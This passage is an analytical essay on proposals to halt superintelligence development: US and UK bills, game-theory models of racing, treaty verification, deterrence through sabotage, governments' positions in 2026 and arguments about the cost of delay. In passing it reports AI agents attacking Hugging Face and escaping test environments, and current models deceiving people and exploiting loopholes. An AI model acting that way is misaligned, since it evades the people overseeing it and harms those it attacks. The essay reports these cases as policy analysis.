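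The British and American bills therefore face the same difficulty, despite their different approaches. To stop superintelligence before it exists, a law has to restrict weaker systems that look like steps towards it, and these include many useful products.

### Could the American bill pass?

Cappelletti of the Associated Press gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. President Trump opposed greater oversight. Even some groups worried about superintelligence had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but said "a more measured approach is necessary".

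Cappelletti reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. He said a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future", which is weaker than the bill's permanent ban, and that he was not speaking for his employer. These endorsements show that some people who build the systems would accept a legal stop, but not that any company would.

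Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill then, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026). Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has backed similar proposals. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders said he "would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

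A friendlier Congress could hold hearings on the bill, which were unlikely before. But the bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Democrats also disagree about a ban. In September, potential presidential candidates were releasing milder plans. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland proposed regulating AI, and Governor Newsom of California ordered faster work on independent oversight of AI companies. If the new Congress passes anything, it is more likely to resemble those plans, or the approval process in the Sanders–Casar bill, than the ban.

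Sanders also cited the midterms as evidence of public demand, because voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. Those results show impressive support for something like the March moratorium. But people have many local reasons to oppose a data centre, including electricity prices and noise, so the votes are weak evidence of whether they want to ban superintelligence.

### National laws as a route to an international halt

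Both superintelligence bills would commit a national government to seeking an international ban. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic prohibition as "a first step toward an international agreement". The bill would require the Home Secretary to pursue a worldwide ban with inspections and enforcement, and to host or co-host a meeting of ministers at least twice a year. The American bill would have the new department work with the State Department on similar agreements.

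The British draft makes the contrast between step-by-step national laws and an international halt less sharp. A campaigner who thinks only a worldwide ban would be enough can still lobby for a national one, and many of the draft's enforcement provisions would be useful in a treaty. Cloud companies would have to keep records of who used their chips. Inspectors could examine a suspected project on a minister's authority, without the two-country agreement that MIRI's draft requires.

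A duty to seek an agreement is weak, however, because a British government that disliked the idea could hold its two meetings a year and achieve nothing. Both national bans would also take effect whether or not any other country joined, which is why some people in the technology industry told Casar they objected to a domestic pause without an international agreement.

The objection is much stronger in the United States than in Britain. Berger described Britain as completely reliant on American and Chinese models, so a British ban would have little effect on the global race and would serve mainly as an example. An American ban would stop several of the leading developers, but if MIRI is right about how close Chinese companies are, it would gain little time.

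## Could rival states agree to a halt and keep to it?

Rival states could agree to a halt if their leaders believed that superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it. They could probably keep to it for some years if inspectors were free to visit suspicious sites. Neither condition held in late 2026. President Trump had called the danger a hoax, and China's government had shown signs of worry without offering to stop.

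People who call a halt unrealistic make one or more of four claims: leaders do not want one, each side would expect the other to cheat, nobody could detect the cheating, and countries outside the agreement would carry on. These claims call for different responses. Inspections, for instance, would help with a fear of cheating but would not persuade a leader who sees no danger.

### What the critics say

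In May 2025 Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, asked Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could pause AI if things went wrong. Vance said he didn't know. If the United States paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He feared that Americans could then end up enslaved to Chinese AI. He did not rule out a pause, and his worry was that China would keep going, so good enough inspections might in principle satisfy him.

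Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, would oppose even a halt that inspectors could verify, because he thinks there is nothing yet to halt. Since at least 2024, he has compared working out how to control superintelligence now to trying to make jet airliners safe in 1925, before anyone had built a jet engine. He also said in 2024 that nobody had a design for a system "smarter than a house cat", which sounds dated now that AI agents have hacked other companies' systems. The jet comparison holds up better, because engineers made flying safe by studying real aircraft and real crashes, and AI may become safe in the same way. But that only works if people survive the early accidents, and MIRI's central argument is that they might not.

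*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is harder for supporters of a halt to dismiss, because it takes the danger seriously. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call a voluntary moratorium "more an aspiration than a viable plan". They argue that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a moratorium, such as hacking, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on.

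### When racing stops making sense

Whether countries would keep a promise to halt depends heavily on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Suppose two countries each choose to halt or race. For each country, winning the race is worth 5, a joint halt 4, losing to the rival 1, and human extinction 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which averages 3. But any superintelligence might kill everyone, whoever builds it, so the risk of extinction lowers the expected value of every outcome in which either country races. The numbers are invented. Different ones would change how high the risk must be before keeping the promise is the better choice, but a higher risk would still favor keeping it.

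| Risk that superintelligence kills everyone | This country's choice | Score if the rival halts | Score if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Halt | 4 | 0.9 |
| 10% | Race | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 50% | Halt | 4 | 0.5 |
| 50% | Race | 2.5 | 1.5 |

At a 10% risk, each country scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2.7 each, although a joint halt would have given them 4 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone cannot solve it, because each country would gain by cheating even if it were sure the other would not.

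At a 50% risk, a country that raced while its rival halted would score 2.5 instead of the 4 it would get from a joint halt. It should race only if it expects the rival to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither side gains by cheating, but each will stop only if it is confident enough that the other will too. With these scores, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the risk passes 20%, the point at which winning alone is worth the same as a joint halt (5 × 0.8 = 4).

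The example also gives a figure for how much confidence is enough. If *q* is the chance that the rival halts, then at a 50% risk a country does better to halt when:

4*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) > 2.5*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 0.4

At a 30% risk, the country would have to be about 74% sure that its rival would keep to the halt. At 90%, it would need to be only about 5% sure, and a government certain that superintelligence was fatal would lose nothing by halting first. So inspections need to be most reliable when leaders are moderately worried. If leaders were as worried as Yudkowsky and Soares, even poor inspections might be enough.

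An agreement between the United States and China depends on whichever government is less worried about superintelligence. If the United States put the risk at 50% and China put it at 10%, China would race to build superintelligence, and the United States would expect this and race too.

The country in front also has less to gain from stopping. If it had a 75% chance of winning and the race carried a 10% risk, racing would be worth 3.6 to it and 1.8 to its rival, while a joint halt would be worth 4 to each. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead over China in computing power and must keep it. If they do have that lead, China should be easier to persuade than the democracies, unless it expected a halt to keep it in second place permanently.

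Real governments can choose more than once, which makes a halt easier to maintain. A country that halts can start again if it catches its rival cheating, so it suffers the worst outcome only if the rival hides its cheating for long enough to win. The time a rival would need to win matters more than whether inspectors catch every violation.

MIRI's model for cooperation is an alliance of former rivals against a common threat. The Second World War is a well-known example. The Soviet Union had a pact with Germany until June 1941, then fought beside Britain and the United States for four years. This is encouraging because it shows how quickly enemies can start to cooperate, but the Soviet government changed sides only after Germany had invaded. States would have to agree to a halt on superintelligence in response to a warning, before the harm occurred.

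### Can inspectors catch a cheat?

The Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging precedent. The treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, banned germ weapons completely but provided for no inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, as part of a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat.

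Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected a few years later, recalled that he had been sure the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended their programme in 1969. Without inspections, Soviet scientists had no good way to find out they were wrong.

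The United States and the Soviet Union did much better with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. They destroyed 2,692 missiles in under four years and inspected each other's bases. American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty worked well during these inspections, which ended in 2001 under its terms. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty.

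Inspections can also miss work at undeclared sites. Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors into its declared sites while it worked elsewhere on enriching uranium for a bomb. Other governments discovered the extent of this only after the 1991 Gulf War. From 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked countries to accept stricter rules that gave inspectors access to undeclared sites. MIRI's draft is weak on this point because the United States and China could each block a surprise inspection on its own soil.

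An AI agreement would share some features with each case. Large data centres and chip factories are about as easy to watch as missile factories. Research on better training methods is more like work on germs, because small groups can do it in ordinary buildings and much of it has innocent uses. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

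That seems right for research and too pessimistic for chips. Biopreparat also shows how much depends on people willing to talk. It stayed hidden for about 15 years although tens of thousands of people worked on it, in the Soviet Union, where speaking out was very dangerous. Exposing a state secret is also dangerous in China today, so MIRI's hopes for whistleblowers are more realistic in the United States.

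### What about countries that refuse to join?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most successful attempt to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, and almost every country belongs to the treaty. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants at least as many countries to adhere to the agreement it drafted.

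If MIRI is right that the world would not survive one superintelligence, a halt that held only as well as the nuclear treaty might not be nearly enough. The world has survived four nuclear-armed states outside that treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built bombs, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that partial membership could make things worse, because careful countries would slow down while reckless ones went ahead. But it argues that outsiders would not have the chips they needed. North Korea could build a reactor from a 1950s British design, but no country can yet make advanced AI chips by itself. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, the coalition would control nearly every important part of the supply chain. It would also stop outsiders from renting its chips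 over the internet. Chips that outsiders already owned would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

This argument is convincing for training large models, at least for the first few years, but not for running capable models that outsiders already have. The team concedes that better training methods might eventually cancel out the coalition's hardware advantage, but expects this to take a country with little computing power many years. It might take much less time if AI systems did the research.

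Researchers could also move to a country outside the agreement, which would gain a lot from recruiting even a handful of the best. The draft's ban on helping forbidden research would therefore apply to members' citizens abroad, and members would pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would also make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

To persuade countries to join, the coalition would offer access to its computing clusters for useful work, and richer members would pay some of the inspection costs of poorer ones. Countries that stayed out could not sell their AI services to members and might also face sanctions. The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of what pressure can do. North Korea is an odd choice because it kept its nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. Iran is a better example because repeated sabotage has set back its nuclear programme, though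 Iran denies wanting a weapon.

Two other cases support the argument better. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret work on nuclear weapons, and both depended too much on American protection to refuse. Both are now essential to the supply of AI chips. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and rich members later paid for poorer ones to comply. Every country has since joined. But industry had affordable substitutes for most of those chemicals, and nobody can offer a substitute to a government that wants superintelligence.

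Even a coalition strong enough to enforce its rules might lack the legitimacy to do so. The Toda Peace Institute raised this objection to Dario Amodei's plan for democracies to coordinate on AI, arguing that any system that excludes large parts of the world will struggle with verification and legitimacy. MIRI's coalition would include China, which answers much of the concern about verification but less of the concern about legitimacy, because two governments would still decide what everyone else could build.

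### Would threats work better than a treaty?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence instead. They argue that a country close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project first. Rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try to dominate the others through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They suggest that countries make it more stable by spelling out how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

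The earlier example shows why this could work even on leaders who doubt the danger. At a 10% risk, a country gains by racing against a halted rival, since it scores 4.5 instead of 4. Suppose that a country scores only 3 if others catch and stop it, because it has wasted its money and made enemies. If *s* is the chance of being stopped, racing is worth:

4.5(1 − *s*) + 3*s*

This is less than 4 once *s* is above one third. A secret three-year project with a one in five chance of being stopped each year would fail 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so moderately good spying and sabotage could be enough.

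Nuclear deterrence is simpler in that it threatens to punish an unmistakable attack, whereas a government sabotaging a rival's AI project has to act before the disaster, on uncertain evidence. AI improves gradually, so the government might never see a clear moment to strike. Striking early could start a war over an ordinary commercial model, while waiting could give the other country time to copy the model's weights to secret locations. The government would also have to be willing to attack a nuclear power.

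*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, but its own threat of sabotage also depends on detecting a rival's secret project in time. A fair reply is that a spy agency needs to notice only a serious bid for dominance, while inspectors under a halt would have to enforce much lower limits. Still, inspectors would make the spies' job easier. MIRI's draft agreement keeps sabotage as a last resort, so the two proposals differ less over using force than over whether governments should first agree on limits and let each other check them.

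*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a route in which governments would first develop the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. They might later use it to halt frontier development worldwide until they had justified confidence that it was safe to continue. The same monitoring would also help a government that relied only on threats.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

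Many governments called for oversight of AI in the autumn of 2026, but hardly any called for a halt. Oversight means checking what developers are doing, and slowing down, or "pacing", means that models improve less quickly. A company can accept a great deal of both and still build superintelligence.

| Who | Oversight | Slowing down | International halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Rejects international oversight | Opposed | Opposed |
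| China's government | Promises national standards and has agreed to talks with Washington | No commitment announced | No commitment announced |
| 22 mostly European countries | Want AI to stay under human control, with binding safety measures | Not their main demand | Not requested |
| UN Secretary-General António Guterres | Wants a global framework within a year | Supports "responsible pacing" | Not requested |
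| Signatories of the Paris Call | Promise outside testing "where appropriate" | Not included | Not included |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Has accepted outside evaluators inside the company | In favour | Only if it is verifiable and includes China |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Wants an industry standards body | In favour, if needed | No clear position |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No clear position | Calls the fears overblown | No clear position |

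Trump took the clearest position. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He compared people who fear AI to those who had warned about global warming. He said the Department of Justice would watch the technology (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*). Earlier that month, he had written in a post that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president (quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

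Four days after the speech, the American and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes it as one of several modest steps from a summit that produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. The name makes the dialogue sound more ambitious than it is, because Trump had just decided that "super intelligence" should replace "artificial intelligence" as the official term.

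Trump turned down a worldwide scheme and accepted talks between two leaders in the same week. That is a little encouraging for MIRI, which wants the United States and China to run the agreement. But an incident channel does not limit AI development, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the summit left competition over technology unresolved. Before the talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged both sides to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and to share AI research. Those steps might at least help each government find out how worried the other is.

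China's position is harder to read. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't set policy, but an official journal would be unlikely to print such a warning if the leadership found the idea ridiculous.

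There is also good evidence that China wants to win. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that China's leaders know where they are behind and are mobilising vast resources to catch up with and surpass the United States. The assurance game shows that a government can fear AI and still race if it expects its rival to keep going. Trump's speech gave Beijing good reason to expect that the United States would.

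Other countries were more supportive of rules. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Roytburg reported that neither the United States nor China supported the declaration. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed it but asked for more, including a halt to recursive self-improvement.

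Some governments that worry about AI also want to build more of it. France organised a Security Council session that week on malicious use and loss of control. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* that President Macron had proposed a day earlier that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model of their own, so that nobody would be a vassal of the great powers. MIRI's draft would probably make that project illegal.

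Guterres came closest to the campaigners' reasoning but did not adopt their demand. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he warned the General Assembly that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. He later said that even Cold War rivals had recognised the need to manage a shared existential risk.

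On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN chief asked countries to create a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he asked the Security Council for common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Both a halt and ordinary regulation would need all of this.

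The summit's host, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared pools of AI chips for poorer regions (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). MIRI's offer of supervised access to chips might appeal to some poorer countries, but others would see it as another way for two great powers to decide what other countries may build.

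The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was milder still. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, the two governments that a halt would need.

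### What the companies would accept

Heads of AI companies went further than most governments. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He called for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of this kind could take over much of the internet.

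Amodei's plan has three parts. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

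He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now believes that even a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI would say that is far too little, but he and MIRI now agree, as they did not three years earlier, that extra time before dangerous models arrive would be valuable.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei's call. Hassabis said that the details needed work but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). In July he had proposed an American-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. He modelled it on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*,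 2026). By October he was stressing the balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities (The Irish Times, *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry*, 2026).

The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue AI development at full speed, and that several executives signed an agreement with Trump in September that relied mainly on self-regulation. But in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, which wrote up their proposal in more detail, recommends using the talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

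On 6 December Amodei went beyond pacing AI development and discussed pausing it. He opposed a pause by the United States alone but would support a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). He called the chance of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). He also doubted that such a halt would last. He preferred a mix of national rules, chip export controls and limits on copying the abilities of leading models (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, 2026).

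Amodei gives up very little by supporting a halt only on a condition he thinks China will almost certainly refuse. His statement still helps campaigners, because it makes China's participation the issue and lets them ask what the United States has done to secure it. But his preferred measures may make that participation less likely. He writes in his essay that pacing could preserve the American lead, and export controls are meant to keep China behind. Chinese leaders might reasonably refuse a halt on those terms even if they were as frightened as he is.

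On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council and asked it for international cooperation, common testing standards and better reporting of incidents. The same day, TIME published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), in which Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, went much further and called for a ban without waiting for another warning shot. Neither of the two governments whose consent a halt would need had even offered to negotiate one.

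## Could a halt do more harm than good?

A halt could do more harm than good if the danger from superintelligence is small, or if researchers could not use the extra time to reduce it. Waiting might lead to millions of avoidable deaths a year, because a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure diseases much sooner. A halt would also give governments new powers of surveillance and might lead them into war. But if the chance of extinction is around 20% and falls steadily during the wait, a delay of several years would probably prevent more deaths than it caused.

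### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed case against a long delay. The paper surprised many of his readers because he is known for warning about human extinction. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He considers only people alive today, and mainly their interest in longer, better lives.

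His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. Superintelligence might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, and at that death rate people would live for about 1,400 years. If building it has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it still raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%

This limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, while most supporters of a halt want to build it later.

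Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. He gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year before superintelligence and about a 0.07% chance afterwards. If the risk of extinction falls at a rate *r*, his formula implies that people should wait until it has dropped to:

(0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + *r*)

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes *r* about 0.105, people should launch when the risk reaches 18.6%. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%. If research removes only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, they should launch immediately in both cases, because waiting would reduce the risk too little.

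A rougher calculation helps show why the answer changes so much. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.78% of the world's eight billion. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.78 percentage points.

The table shows how many lives a year's delay would save on average, for comparison with those 62 million deaths. The last column also counts ten future people for every person alive today.

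| Risk of extinction now | Share of that risk removed in a year | Lives saved, people alive today | Lives saved, including future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 8 million | 88 million |
| 20% | 1% | 16 million | 176 million |
| 20% | 10% | 160 million | 1.8 billion |
| 50% | 10% | 400 million | 4.4 billion |

If the calculation includes just the people alive today, the delay is worthwhile only when the risk is high and falls by a tenth each year. If it also includes future people, the delay is worthwhile in every row. Ten future people for each living one is a cautious estimate for anyone who thinks humanity could last thousands of years.

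At a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, this comparison favours a much longer wait than Bostrom's eight months, mostly because he uses a higher death rate. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which would be 200 million deaths, more than three times the real number. His model therefore overstates the harm of a short delay by about three times. He chose the rate because it gives people an average of 40 years to live, but most people's chance of dying stays low for decades and then rises. With the real death rate, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years, or slightly less because the people alive today are getting older.

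Other assumptions can also reverse the result. At a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best in the model. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, the best wait returns to zero. Bostrom does not derive a policy from these numbers.

Progress in medicine would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years if ordinary research were about to slow ageing dramatically, but he does not estimate how likely that is. MIRI's draft would keep AI for drug discovery legal, so some of AI's medical benefits would still arrive during a halt. People who are old or seriously ill now have the least time to wait, so they would lose the most from any delay.

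Many readers objected that the paper leaves out future generations. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, also argues that most people would not accept a serious risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, a condition close to the public support that FLI's statement requires.

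In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not call a focus on existing people the correct view, though it might be part of a more plausible one. Another reader reran his model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to help future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait rose from eight months to 11 years. It rose by at least four years for every combination of risk and progress in the original table.

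But caring about future people does not always favour waiting. While humanity waits, it remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that superintelligence might help prevent. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. This is a reason not to wait until AI is almost certainly safe, but it is not a reason to go ahead while the risk is 20%.

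### Who would end up with too much power?

A halt requires surveillance of chips and researchers, and a government could abuse that surveillance. Bostrom fears that a strong enforcement system could push the world towards totalitarianism.

Scher and colleagues answer that power is more likely to end up in a few hands without a halt. On the current path, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave one to ten people in control of it. If it obeyed them, they might gain so much economic and military power that nobody could remove them. A halt would give the public time to decide who should control such a system. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and controls shared by several countries to guard against abuse.

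This reply assumes that developers can control what they build. MIRI's main argument is that they can't, in which case the company would lose power along with everyone else. The reply should therefore appeal most to people who disagree with MIRI about alignment. If alignment is easy, a tiny group might control everyone else, and a halt could prevent that. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom's comparison leaves out this outcome, which could be worse than death for the people being controlled.

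A badly designed halt could concentrate power without making anyone safer. Bostrom warns that if a country stopped its companies but exempted its armed forces, the work could move into the military, with less public scrutiny and a greater risk of a coup. An international ban that covered military projects could avoid this, but he thinks it would be more likely to become permanent, because no country would be free to continue the work.

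Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the broader idea of keeping powerful AI away from most people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that this kind of nonproliferation makes society more brittle. It leaves a few companies in control of the permitted models, so a flaw in one model can affect everything that depends on it, and fewer people learn to defend against AI. When the technology spreads anyway, because training gets cheaper and the knowledge is widespread, society is less prepared.

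Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient by putting defences where attacks happen. Email filters, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether or not an AI wrote it. They disagree with supporters of a halt because they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and do not think a superintelligence beyond human control is a useful basis for policy.

Scher and colleagues support better defences but do not think these would be enough. Some attacks are much cheaper than the defences against them. They suggest biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders could eventually win, attacks might come before the defences are ready. For example, engineers may one day be able to protect every power grid and hospital from hacking, but AI could learn to attack them before that work is finished.

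Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about ordinary misuse than about superintelligence. A society with many defenders can recover from fraud and most cyberattacks, and learn from them, but that doesn't help if the first serious failure is irreversible. Their argument also applies less to a halt than to a licence for a few favoured companies, because a halt would stop the leaders too and let everyone keep using existing models. It still applies to those models, though, because attackers could study the same ageing systems for years while defenders would need permission to train better ones.

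### Would progress pile up during a halt?

Bostrom warns that chips and better methods could build up during a pause, then cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. The jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would have had no practice with intermediate systems.

Better methods could cause the larger jump. If methods improve threefold each year, as MIRI assumes, ten years of unrestricted research would let a training run achieve what would have taken about 59,000 times as much computation at the start (3¹⁰). At a tenth of that pace, the gain would be only threefold. A halt that limited chips but not research could therefore leave the world worse off than before.

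MIRI's draft is less strict about chips, since monitored factories could keep making them. Companies would already have the hardware for training runs about 500 times larger than the limit, so lifting it overnight would permit a large jump even without new chips. The coalition could avoid this by raising the limit gradually. If the limit rose tenfold each year, it would take almost three years to reach the size of today's largest runs.

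The danger is greater if the agreement collapses, because each country would then have a stock of chips and a reason to use them before its rivals did. MIRI suggests switches that would let countries disable each other's clusters. These would help if they still worked during a crisis.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, proposed a different kind of agreement in *AI 2040*. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would slow AI development together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They would restrain progress in training methods while the supply of computing power grew. One person who worked on the project would instead restrict chips heavily while methods continued to improve. Because researchers need chips for experiments, this person expects methods would improve slowly enough to gain 15 to 30 years.

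Both versions of a halt leave something uncontrolled. If chips are plentiful, a breakthrough in methods would have an immediate effect. If chips are scarce but research is unrestricted, somebody might find a method that works on modest hardware, and inspectors could no longer enforce the halt.

A critic of Plan A expects that kind of discovery and would punish researchers for sharing important ideas about AI. The AI Futures Project replied that such punishment would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. Another participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials both learned of a very efficient method through their inspections, since each government could then secretly run its own superintelligence. The critic accepted that extinction would still be likely at that point, but wanted to delay reaching it.

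### Can safety research advance without better models?

MIRI expects researchers to use a halt to solve alignment, but its draft would stop them from building the systems they most need to understand. Bostrom thinks safety research will speed up sharply once an AGI exists, because researchers could then test the actual system, watch how it fails as they increase its abilities, and use it to help with their work. He therefore thinks the best time for a pause is after developers have built AGI and before they release it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, that pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

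This burst of progress is an assumption of the model, and no one has measured it. It is plausible, since engineers usually learn more from a real machine than from a theory about one. But the plan works only if developers can contain a dangerous system while they study it, and if competing companies are willing to wait. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in July 2026, so containment is not guaranteed. MIRI would stop earlier because it doubts that people could recover if either condition failed.

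Researchers would still have plenty to study during a halt, because they could keep working on every model that existed when it began. Those models already deceive people and exploit loopholes in ways that nobody can reliably prevent. A method for preventing this behavior that fails on them would probably fail on a superintelligence too, but researchers would not know whether a method that succeeds would also work on a much more capable system.

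Some critics of MIRI's report argued that alignment research needs more than time. Money, computing power and capable AI assistants all help, and a ban on AI research would reduce some of them. A defender of the report replied that a team with a good reason could ask the international body for more computing power. But both governments would have to accept the exception, and a useful experiment might closely resemble forbidden research.

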